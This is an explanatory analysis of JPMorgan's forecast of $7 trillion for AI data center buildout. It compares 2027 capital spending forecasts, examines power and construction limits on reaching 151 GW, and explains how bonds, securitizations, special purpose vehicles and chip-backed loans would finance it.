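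According to the November note, by 2031 the funding needed for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, could be four times the funding needed for another category, but it is unclear which one. 东方财富网 uses a Chinese phrase that means roughly "supporting power facilities", and 中财网 uses one closer to "power supply equipment". Neither gives the original English. It may have been "powered shell", an industry term for a building that has electricity connected but no computers in it, which a translator could easily have mistaken for power equipment.

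The two readings differ greatly. In Lee and Greenbaum's figures for 2031, computing costs 15 times as much as power but 2.6 times as much as data centers, or 2.2 times as much as data centers and power together.

If JPMorgan meant power equipment, power would have to cost almost four times as much, relative to chips, as Lee and Greenbaum assume. Companies pay more when they build their own power plants, but that is a very large difference. If JPMorgan meant powered shells, a ratio of four would require more than half of the chips bought in 2031 to go into existing buildings, while Lee and Greenbaum assume 30%. That could happen if companies replaced their chips about every four years.

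中财网 also gives the ratio directly after reporting that funding is moving from physical data centers to computing hardware. That context suggests a comparison with buildings, so "powered shell" is the likelier reading, but without the original wording the ratio can't be used to divide up the $7 trillion. Even if that reading is correct, the ratio compares funding needs in a single year, when many of the buildings would already be standing, rather than the cost of a new data center.

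### Can companies build 151 GW in five years?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a constant load of 200 MW uses as much electricity as 170,000 average US households. At that rate, 151 GW would use as much as 128 million households, which is nearly every household in the United States, though the data centers won't all be in one country.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much companies will build:

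- The property firm JLL expects worldwide capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, an increase of 97 GW, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).
- Morgan Stanley expects growth from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, or 180 GW in four years, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026).
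- Citi's forecast was for 55 GW of new capacity for AI by the end of the decade.

JPMorgan's pace of 30 GW a year is well below Morgan Stanley's 45 GW. The comparison is rough because JLL and Morgan Stanley disagree on how much capacity exists today, which suggests that they count different things.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects less growth. Its November 2026 outlook has data centers doubling their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported. The increase of roughly 500 terawatt-hours is what 57 GW would use running continuously. Data centers seldom draw their full capacity, so companies would have to build more than that. If new sites drew two-thirds of their capacity on average, companies would need to build about 86 GW, still far less than 151 GW. JPMorgan's forecast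 period ends a year later, which explains only part of the gap.

The IEA named grid connection delays as one limit on growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into a single unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects that companies won't build them all. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie also considers much of the planned US construction speculative, according to *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII*, a Reuters Plus article that the consultancy sponsored. Announced projects are therefore poor evidence that companies will reach 151 GW.

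Companies can avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. But JPMorgan's strategists noted in November 2025 that gas turbines took three to four years to arrive and that nuclear plants had historically taken more than a decade to build. At those lead times, a turbine ordered in early 2027 would arrive in 2030 or 2031. Data centers that open before then need a grid connection, equipment already on order or some other source of power. Lee and Greenbaum also list transformers, switchgear (which controls and protects electrical circuits), cooling systems, permits and skilled workers among the bottlenecks.

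Power supply is only about 5% of the cost of a data center, but the rest earns nothing without it. If chips last five years, a gigawatt of them loses about $450 million in value every month, whether or not they are running. Suppose private generation costs $5 billion per gigawatt, twice Lee and Greenbaum's figure. An owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle would recover the extra $2.5 billion by starting less than six months sooner. High turbine prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop the buildout, but it is a more serious problem if manufacturers cannot deliver the turbines.

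Building and investment were still accelerating in August 2026 despite constraints on power, workers and community support, according to research by JLL, Synergy Research and the Uptime Institute described in *Reports* (Vincent, 2026). The capacity in JPMorgan's forecast looks possible, but the lead times and the IEA's projection make a delay more likely than an early finish.

A delay would affect the timing of spending more than the cost per gigawatt. If companies finished only 110 GW by the end of 2031, that capacity would cost about $5.1 trillion at JPMorgan's rate, and much of the remaining $1.9 trillion would move into later years. Lee and Greenbaum expect bottlenecks to slow the buildout without making it much smaller. They see a greater danger if many projects stall at once, because investors might then doubt that the revenue will arrive in time, and companies might cancel data centers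 they had only meant to postpone.

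## Is $1.4 trillion in 2027 high or low compared with other forecasts?

JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion is higher than the forecasts for the big American cloud companies alone, but it also covers other companies. Adding the smaller AI cloud companies to Goldman Sachs' forecast brings it to almost the same total. JPMorgan's growth rate is harder to reconcile with the others, since no other major forecaster expects spending to nearly double.

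### The forecasts side by side

新浪财经 (2026) reported in September that Goldman strategists led by Ryan Hammond expect the usual five hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, 54% more than in 2026. That forecast was $100 billion above the analyst consensus, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX as a sixth company. Moody's, another rating agency, adds CoreWeave instead, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The highest total is from the market research firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It is higher partly because it includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

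The London firm Entext expects growth to slow to about 25%, according to a brief mention in 东方财富网. The Swiss bank UBS forecasts the same rate, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the reported numbers.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
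| TrendForce | October 14 | Usual five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| JPMorgan | Late November | AI industry | Somewhat above $700 billion* | $1.4 trillion | Nearly 100% |
| S&P Global Ratings | August 27 | Usual five and SpaceX | Not reported | Over $1.3 trillion | Not reported |
| Goldman Sachs | September 25 | Usual five | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | 54% |
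| Analyst consensus | September 25 | Usual five | Not reported | $1.1 trillion | 38%, on Goldman's base* |
| Moody's | December 1 | Usual five and CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion | Over 25%* |
| Entext | Reported November 26 | Hyperscalers | Not reported | Not reported | About 25% |
| UBS | July | Hyperscalers | Not reported | Not reported | 25% |

Moody's published its latest figures a few days after JPMorgan, so age alone does not explain why the lower forecasts are low. Those figures had barely changed since July, when Moody's expected $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027, according to Webull. Its latest 2027 forecast of "over $1 trillion" is a minimum, so Moody's may expect growth of more than 25%.

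Even the consensus forecast depends on who calculates it. *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, from the asset manager Apollo, puts it at about $1 trillion for 2026 and roughly $2 trillion for 2030. If spending rose evenly between those years, the five-year total would be $7.5 trillion. But S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus of $5.3 trillion by 2030 for five hyperscalers. The two must cover different companies or use estimates from different dates.

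### Why the totals are not directly comparable

The first difference is whether a total includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 covers robots and satellites as well as data centers, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Press reports describe Goldman's $1.2 trillion as AI infrastructure spending, but they compare it with a consensus for total capital spending. Goldman's figure for hyperscaler spending in an earlier article, *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2025), explicitly included non-AI items. The $1.2 trillion therefore probably covers all capital spending.

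Leased data centers also make the forecasts harder to compare. Amazon's guidance, its forecast for investors, covers cash capital spending, according to *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026). It should therefore include the chips that Amazon installs in a rented building but not the building. In October, Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which suggests that Microsoft's figure does include some capacity that other companies build. JPMorgan starts from gigawatts, so it very probably counts a data center whether a hyperscaler owns it or rents it.

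In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's estimated the five hyperscalers' leases that had not yet begun at $662 billion. By the middle of the year, that estimate had reached $1 trillion. *AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, finds that such commitments go well beyond the companies' current capital spending.

Adding neoclouds' spending to Goldman's figures roughly adjusts for the number of companies. Bloomberg Intelligence expects neoclouds to spend $755 billion from 2027 to 2030, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It expects their spending to grow about 40% in 2027 and less than 10% in 2028. If growth then stays at the 2028 rate through 2030, neoclouds would spend about $120 billion in 2026 and $170 billion in 2027. The combined totals would be about $920 billion in 2026 and just under $1.4 trillion in 2027.

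JPMorgan's total for 2027 looks in line with other forecasts if it includes all the capital spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds. The combined spending of those two groups leaves out Chinese companies and SpaceX, but a count of the whole industry should include at least their AI data centers.

### What does "nearly double" start from?

"Nearly double" implies 2026 spending of a little over $700 billion, and four companies alone expect to spend more than that. Their October guidance was $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Alphabet, $135 to $145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft, a total of $720 to $740 billion. KBRA attributes around 89% of the spending by its group of seven AI companies to these four. At that share, all seven would spend $810 to $830 billion, close to the $800 billion figure from Goldman and Moody's.

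The growth rate to $1.4 trillion depends heavily on which base we choose:

| 2026 base | Spending covered | Growth to $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | A round number for comparison | 100% |
| $720 to $740 billion | Guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 89% to 94% |
| $800 billion | Goldman's five companies or Moody's six | 75% |
| $920 billion | Goldman's five companies plus neoclouds | 52% |
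| $957 billion | TrendForce's nine companies | 46% |

Most of these growth rates compare spending by a few companies in 2026 with spending by a whole industry in 2027, so they are not real forecasts. Guidance from four companies seems to confirm JPMorgan's "nearly double" only because of the same kind of mismatch.

JPMorgan's base makes more sense if it includes only AI spending. The $920 billion for hyperscalers and neoclouds would then contain about $700 billion for AI and $220 billion for everything else, such as Amazon's warehouses and satellites. But the 2027 forecast would then be higher than it looks. If the other spending stayed at $220 billion, the same companies would spend about $1.6 trillion in total, well above the $1.4 trillion we get by adding neocloud spending to Goldman's forecast.

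If the strategists instead count all capital spending, their 2027 figure is close to Goldman's, but the base they measure growth from is too low, and true growth would be nearer 50%. The $1.4 trillion more likely covers only AI spending, because press accounts describe it as AI-related and it equals the yearly average of the $7 trillion data center program. That would put JPMorgan near the top of the range of forecasts.

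### Earlier forecasts were much too low

Goldman Sachs found in December 2025 that the consensus forecast for capital spending had been too low two years running. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' estimates implied growth of about 20%, but spending grew by more than 50% each year. S&P also expected growth of 20% in 2025, but the five hyperscalers' spending rose 68% to $437 billion, according to iStart.

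When Goldman published that finding, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, which analysts had raised from $465 billion that autumn. That was 21% more than the $437 billion spent in 2025, almost the same growth forecast that had been wrong twice. Goldman's strategists thought the estimate could be as much as $200 billion too low, because earlier technology booms had taken a larger share of the economy. The current estimate of $800 billion is 52% above the December consensus and $73 billion above even Goldman's upper limit.

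Analysts corrected much of the error within a few weeks, once companies announced their plans. In November 2025, the research firm CreditSights expected about $602 billion in capital spending from the top five companies (Chalfin and Pugh 2025, *Technology*). By February 9, 2026, it had raised its estimate to about $750 billion, after guidance from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta far exceeded the consensus (Chalfin and Pugh 2026, *Tech*).

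Longer-range forecasts became outdated even faster. In January, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Moody's expected at least $3 trillion of data center investment over five years. The six companies Moody's follows are now on course to spend more than $1.8 trillion in the first two of those years, although that includes some spending on things other than data centers. After the first quarter of 2026, S&P didn't expect the five largest cloud companies to reach $1 trillion until 2029, according to FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. By August, S&P was forecasting over $1.3 trillion by 2027, though that figure included SpaceX.

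Estimates for 2027 have also risen. In June the consensus was $920 billion, or growth of 22%, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. At the time, Hammond's team at Goldman had a base case of $1.1 trillion, which assumed that AI investment would reach 2% to 3% of economic output, as in the railway and automobile booms. By September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion, and Goldman had raised its estimate to $1.2 trillion.

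Goldman's June report also had an extreme case of $1.4 trillion, the same amount JPMorgan now forecasts for a wider group. Hammond's team calculated it from the cash hyperscalers could generate and the amount high-grade bond investors could lend. It was closer to a limit on what the companies could fund than a forecast of their spending.

### Is the consensus likely to be too low again?

If the $1.1 trillion consensus is 25% too low, roughly the smallest error of the past three years, the five hyperscalers alone would spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027. If the error is as large as it was for 2026, they would spend about $1.7 trillion, and JPMorgan's forecast would be too low.

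The errors could plausibly continue because analysts rely on company guidance, which companies have tended to raise during the year. In January 2026, guidance from the four largest spenders totaled a little over $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. By July, it totaled at least $720 billion. The companies haven't yet given comparable figures for 2027, so analysts are forecasting without the kind of information they used to correct their estimates last winter.

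But three errors in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same boom. Analysts have also raised their growth forecasts. Measured from Goldman's base, the consensus now implies growth of 38%, up from the roughly 20% they predicted in each of the previous three years.

For forecasts to miss by the same percentage again, companies would also have to build far more than before. The five hyperscalers increased their spending by about $177 billion in 2025 and are set to add about $363 billion in 2026. To reach $1.4 trillion, they would have to add $600 billion in 2027. Moody's thinks shortages of chips and power will make building slower and more expensive, though it doesn't expect demand to weaken.

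Slower construction delays spending to later years, while higher prices raise the cost of whatever companies do build. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported, and it attributes part of the increase in spending to more expensive equipment. If forecasters underestimate 2027 spending again, part of the reason may be higher prices rather than extra computing capacity.

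Some estimates have also begun to fall. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its 2027 to 2030 forecast for neoclouds by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion, because of infrastructure limits, worse financing conditions and growing concern about data center expansion. It lowered its estimates for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. The revisions described here from earlier years were all upward.

The record is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of 25% growth, which resemble the ones that proved wrong before. JPMorgan already forecasts much faster growth than the consensus, so the record gives little reason to raise its number by a fixed percentage.

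### Third-quarter results and the first signs for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter, by Fitzgerald's count. A year before, analysts had expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026.

If the four companies kept spending at their third-quarter rate, they would spend about $840 billion in 2027, 15% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. Amazon accounts for most of that increase. Its capital spending rose from $53.1 billion in the second quarter to $75.9 billion in the third, and four quarters at the higher level would come to $304 billion. Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment exceeded $51 billion in the third quarter, but a full year at that rate would only match the top of its 2026 guidance.

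The same companies' guidance suggests that growth in their spending will pause in the fourth quarter. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 to $225 billion for the rest of the year, about the same as in the third quarter. Their combined guidance also fell slightly in October, for the first time in 2026, because of Microsoft's delayed deliveries.

Starting from $215 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, the four companies would have to increase spending by only 2% to 3% a quarter to spend 25% more in 2027 than in 2026. Growth of 50%, close to Goldman's forecast, would take increases of about 10% a quarter. Growth of 90%, roughly what "nearly double" means, would take about 20% a quarter. The companies increased spending by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, but they would have to come close to that four times in a row, from a higher level.

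Amazon has told investors that its spending will increase significantly in 2027 but has not given a number, and Fitzgerald describes the early guidance for the year as qualitative. Amazon announced its original $200 billion plan for 2026 in February of that year. If the companies keep to the same calendar, they will release their first figures for 2027 early that year, and those figures will show whether growth near 100% is realistic.

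## Which kinds of borrowing would pay for it?

JPMorgan's strategists expect companies to borrow for AI in several debt markets, which differ in what lenders can claim if a project fails. Some of the debt is backed by all the earnings of a company like Nvidia, and some by chips that may be out of date in five years.

| Kind of debt | Who borrows | What repays it | JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
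| High-grade corporate bonds | Large technology companies | The whole company's income | $450 billion |
| Project-level bonds | A company that owns one data center | Rent from that data center | No separate figure |
| Leveraged finance | Neoclouds and data center developers | Income of a riskier company or project | $65 billion |
| Securitized products | Owners of finished data centers | Rent from one or more buildings | $25 to $35 billion |
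| Private credit and loans secured on chips | Special purpose vehicles, neoclouds and some large technology companies | Mostly lease payments | Not reported |

Some project-level bonds have high-grade ratings, so the $450 billion probably includes part of that market.

### High-grade corporate bonds

When a company such as Amazon or Nvidia sells an ordinary bond, it pledges no particular asset and repays investors from its overall income. If one of its data centers turns out to be useless, it still owes the full amount, and its shareholders bear the loss. Bondholders go unpaid only if the failure is big enough to bankrupt the company, though the market price of their bonds can fall long before that.

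The main buyers are insurers, pension funds and bond funds, many of which want to lend long-term. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 had maturities of more than five years.

Nvidia's $25 billion debt sale on June 15, 2026 shows how quickly a strong company can raise money this way. 金融界 reported that investors placed $85 billion of orders, or $3.40 for every dollar on offer. That ratio probably overstates demand, because investors often ask for more than they want when they expect a popular deal to be rationed. The buyers lent to a supplier of the AI boom and have no claim on any data center.

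### Project-level bonds

A company that owns one data center and has no other business sells a project-level bond and repays it from the rent.

Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centers, borrowed this way for its Beacon Point site in Nueces County, Texas. In May 2026 it signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion with a tenant it did not name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). A month later its subsidiary sold $4.25 billion of bonds on the strength of that lease. Hut 8 (2026) and J.P. Morgan give these terms:

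- The bonds pay 6.129% interest, 1.65 percentage points more than US government bonds.
- The subsidiary repays the principal gradually, with the last payment due in 2042.
- The money covers 95% of the project's cost.
- The tenant has a rating of AA- or higher and also pays the building's taxes, insurance and maintenance.
- Moody's rates the bonds Baa2, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating.
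- Investors have no claim on Hut 8's other assets.

The rent should more than cover the payments. Repaying $4.25 billion in equal installments over 15 years at this interest rate takes about $440 million a year. The lease brings in an average of about $650 million a year, roughly one and a half times as much.

The bonds do not appear to pay for any chips. At 95% of cost, they imply a project cost of about $4.5 billion, or $12.7 million per megawatt for 352 megawatts of computing capacity, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a building and its cooling alone. At the unit costs used by Van Nieuwerburgh and by Lee and Greenbaum, the tenant would spend another $9 to $12 billion to fill the site with chips, servers and networking. The bonds would then cover only 26% to 31% of the cost of a working data center. This is another reason the borrowed share of the whole buildout is lower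 than the loan-to-cost ratios of individual deals.

Beacon Point was unbuilt and had no revenue when investors bought its bonds, but the bonds still counted as high-grade because of the tenant. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advises on such deals, argues that a rating on one of these bonds is in substance a rating of the lease. The tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent cap the bond's rating, and the terms of the lease determine how close the bond comes to that cap. Rating agencies look for a lease that lasts as long as the debt, does not let the tenant leave for convenience, and limits how much rent the tenant can withhold if the power or service fails.

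Even so, Beacon Point's bonds are rated at least five steps below the tenant. Clifford Chance attributes gaps like this to risks in the structure of the deal, such as the developer not finishing the building.

Investors also seem to care whether a strong company rents the site or only guarantees someone else's rent. In April 2026 Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of bonds for its River Bend site in Louisiana, where the tenant is Fluidstack, an unrated company with backing from Google. Those bonds paid a spread 0.2 percentage points higher than Beacon Point's, a difference of $8.5 million a year on Beacon Point's debt. Clifford Chance considers Beacon Point's stronger lease a plausible but unproven reason, since the deals also differed in timing and in protections against construction problems.

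Depending so heavily on one tenant can also hurt investors. KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of bonds for a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan that Oracle has leased in full. Investors have a claim on the buildings, but their main risk is Oracle, whose own bonds had a spread close to junk levels in August. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, the Michigan bonds would very probably lose theirs too.

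In the United States, Hut 8 offered the Beacon Point bonds only to large institutions, under Rule 144A. If the project fails, Hut 8 could lose about $220 million, the roughly 5% of the cost that the bonds don't cover, and the bondholders would bear the rest of the loss.

In August, JPMorgan's analysts expected about $85 billion of data center project financing in 2026 and thought the total could easily pass $100 billion if most planned projects went ahead, 金融界 reported. The analysts had counted six completed high-grade deals and identified seven more.

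### Leveraged finance

Neoclouds and smaller developers usually can't get an investment-grade rating, so they pay more to borrow. JPMorgan's strategists expect them to raise $65 billion in 2027, about a seventh of the high-grade total. The buyers of this debt are mostly high-yield bond funds and other investors that accept a greater risk of default for higher interest.

CoreWeave's $5.25 billion offering in April 2026 consisted of $1.75 billion of ordinary bonds and $3.5 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Convertible bonds usually pay less interest because investors can also gain if the share price rises. Both kinds were unsecured, so buyers have no first claim on CoreWeave's chips.

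Neoclouds, or specialist computing companies, often pledge their chips as collateral. They have borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. If a neocloud fails, lenders with a claim on its chips get the first share of the proceeds from selling them, and holders of unsecured bonds share what is left.

Developers usually offer lenders security. Prior (2026) reported that a subsidiary of Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of secured bonds at 7% interest in June 2026. The rate is only 0.9 percentage points above Beacon Point's, but the bonds mature in 2031, 11 years earlier. If the subsidiary hasn't earned enough by then to repay them, it will have to find new lenders.

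Support from a hyperscaler doesn't always make a project's debt high-grade. Clifford Chance finds that bonds end up as high-yield when the support is limited or begins only once the tenant starts paying rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes TeraWulf's Lake Mariner project, which has $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75% interest. Google backs the project's leases, but its support for each one takes effect only when that lease begins. This probably helps explain the interest rate, because until then investors rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings.

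A fund manager at Wellington estimated that AI infrastructure made up 20% of new high-yield bonds in 2026, up from 5% in 2025, according to 央广网's *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (2026).

### Securitized products

When the owner of finished data centers securitizes their rent, bondholders can collect from both the rent and a sale of the buildings if the company that sells the bonds owns them. If that company rents the buildings instead, bondholders can collect only the rental income, as S&P Global (2024) explains in its rating criteria.

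The bonds come in layers. Money goes to the top layer first, then to the next, and the original owner keeps whatever remains. Suppose ten data centers are worth $1 billion and together earn $60 million a year after costs. Their owner sells $700 million of bonds and keeps a $300 million stake. The table shows what happens if the rent later halves, or if the bondholders have to sell the buildings for $600 million. (For simplicity, the example leaves out regular repayments of principal.)

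| Layer | Amount | Interest owed per year | Paid when rent is $60 million | Paid when rent is $30 million | Received from a $600 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $500 million | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | $500 million |
| Middle | $150 million | $9 million | $9 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| Junior | $50 million | $4 million | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Owner's stake | $300 million | None | $22 million | $0 | $0 |

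The senior investors lose nothing in either case, even though the buildings lose 40% of their value. An insurer that needs very safe bonds can therefore buy the senior layer, and a fund that wants a higher return can buy the junior one.

Rating agencies disagree about how safe the top layer can be. CloudHQ, a data center company, sold $1.4 billion of such bonds in 2026, and Moody's and Fitch gave one layer their highest ratings, Aaa and AAA. S&P caps these bonds at A+, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody's unveils data center ratings methodology with no ratings cap*. The case for the top rating is that many tenants are among the safest companies in the world and will probably keep needing cloud computing. GlobalCapital nevertheless sides with S&P in *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS*.

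Pooling is the weaker part of the protection. It helps when one tenant in ten leaves, but a general fall in demand for AI would affect every building at once. Some deals have no pool. Traders Union's *BODI Commercial Mortgage Trust wins provisional ratings for Virginia data center CMBS* describes another 2026 securitization, which depends on one building with one tenant. Its top layer still received a provisional AAA rating from Morningstar DBRS.

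JPMorgan's forecast of $25 to $35 billion probably overstates how much new building these bonds will pay for. Clifford Chance explains that a bank or private credit fund typically lends the money for construction, and bonds, including securitizations, repay that loan once the data center is running. The Virginia deal is helping an investor buy an existing building. Adding the construction loans to the later securitizations would count some data centers twice.

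### Private credit and special purpose vehicles

Press accounts of the November note give no figure for private credit. The June forecast did include $1.4 trillion of "alternative capital", which averages $280 billion a year, more than four times the 2027 forecast for leveraged finance.

Morgan Stanley has already underestimated how willing hyperscalers would be to borrow in their own names. In 2025 it expected private credit to supply about $800 billion, or 70%, of the outside debt for their computing needs from 2025 to 2028, and corporate debt to supply only about $200 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. By Goldman Sachs' count, the hyperscalers passed that $200 billion in corporate debt in less than two years.

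Private lenders often work through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction. Epoch AI describes a large one that is buying more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leasing them for five years to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A group led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to the vehicle. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, an Anthropic supplier, has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

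| Layer | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the chips sold for $10 billion. Holders of the A1 and A2 layers would receive that $10 billion, and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $20 billion. Investors in the B layer would lose everything. Broadcom's maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion, so as long as it could pay, A1 and A2 holders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion. Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, has therefore taken on most of the risk that Anthropic fails.

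Suppliers can also promise to cover a fall in an asset's value, which is called a residual value guarantee. Suppose a vehicle buys chips for $100 million and leases them out for four years, and the supplier guarantees that they will be worth at least $30 million at the end. If they sell for $18 million, the supplier pays the other $12 million. Lenders are willing to lend more at the start because they can count on the $30 million.

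Nvidia has given residual value guarantees for several data center projects, 央广网 reported. It is also backing OpenAI's lease at a planned 8-gigawatt site in Ohio. The lease is worth roughly $100 billion, about four times what Nvidia raised in its June bond sale. In a separate $6.3 billion deal, Nvidia agreed to buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth.

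If companies had bought too many chips, resale prices would fall, and Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees while its own sales were shrinking, which would make the guarantees harder to honor just when lenders needed them. The investors who bought Nvidia's bonds in June are exposed to that risk too.

### Why chips force fast repayment

Lenders want a borrower to repay at least as fast as the collateral loses value. Aircraft have backed long leases for decades, but Van Nieuwerburgh considers AI chips weaker collateral because they have a shorter economic life and a new design can make them obsolete.

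Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 6% to buy chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If it repays the loan over 15 years, as it might for a building, it pays $10.3 million a year. After three years it still owes $86 million, but the chips are worth only $40 million. If it repays over five years, it owes $44 million at that point, much closer to what the lender could recover, but it pays $23.7 million a year, 2.3 times as much.

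Even with the five-year loan, the borrower would owe slightly more after three years than the chips would be worth, so a careful lender would also ask for a down payment or a guarantee.

If Anthropic's lease payments have to repay all $34.5 billion of debt in five years at about 6% interest, they will come to roughly $8 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 (about $9 billion), but only a sixth of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. Hut 8's subsidiary borrowed about an eighth as much, but needs about a twentieth as much cash each year because it can repay the debt from 15 years of rent.

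If financing shifts from buildings to chips, as JPMorgan's strategists expect, annual repayments will rise faster than total debt, and companies will have to borrow again every few years to replace their equipment. In August, the bank's analysts thought the market for chip-backed debt could reach trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. (The Chinese account says "century", almost certainly a translation error.) At Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs, chips would make up around $4 trillion of the $7 trillion buildout, so a debt market of that size would finance a large share of all AI chips.

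### Amazon's $80 billion facility

Amazon has arranged to borrow up to $80 billion to buy hardware, with some of that hardware as collateral, according to 中财网's *亚马逊拓展融资工具 设立最高800亿美元硬件担保融资安排* (2026). Amazon disclosed the arrangement in a quarterly filing in October. It did not specify which assets would serve as collateral, and a spokesperson declined to comment, 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026) reported.

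The $80 billion is an upper limit, because Amazon can choose how much to draw between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. If it drew the full amount evenly over those seven quarters, it would borrow about $46 billion in 2027, or about a tenth of the $450 billion forecast. None of that would count as public bonds. Borrowing about $11 billion a quarter would cover only 15% of Amazon's capital spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

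The facility slightly weakens the position of holders of Amazon's ordinary bonds, because its lenders could take their share of the hardware first if Amazon defaulted.

Amazon was also in talks to move about $8 billion of Nvidia chips into a vehicle funded by investors, according to a Financial Times report cited in KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*. Amazon would then lease the chips back, according to The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026). Investors would own the chips in the proposed vehicle and Amazon would owe rent, whereas Amazon owns the hardware and owes the debt under the $80 billion facility. SpaceX chose the leasing method in October, when it secured commitments of about $40 billion from an Apollo entity that will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX.

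### What stays off the balance sheet

The BIS uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but mostly don't appear on a company's balance sheet. In a typical arrangement, a hyperscaler holds a minority stake in a vehicle that borrows to build a data center. The hyperscaler also signs a long lease on the data center, and the vehicle uses the rent to repay its lenders. This allows the hyperscaler to make smaller payments over many years instead of a large one upfront.

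Meta did this with its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which cost around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta sold an 80% stake to investors. Special purpose vehicles hold roughly $27 billion of debt, according to Columbia Business School. Meta will rent the site and has also given a residual value guarantee.

The table gives the usual treatment under US accounting rules, though individual contracts can differ.

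| Obligation | On the technology company's balance sheet? | In the $450 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own high-grade bonds for AI | Yes | Yes |
| Money drawn from a hardware-backed facility | Yes | No |
| Rent on a data center already in use | Yes, as a lease liability | No |
| Rent on a data center not yet delivered | No | No |
| Debt of a separate vehicle that owns its data center or chips | Usually not | Only if the vehicle sells public high-grade bonds |
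| Guarantee of another company's rent or an asset's value | Usually only a small part | No |
| Equipment ordered but not yet delivered | No | No |

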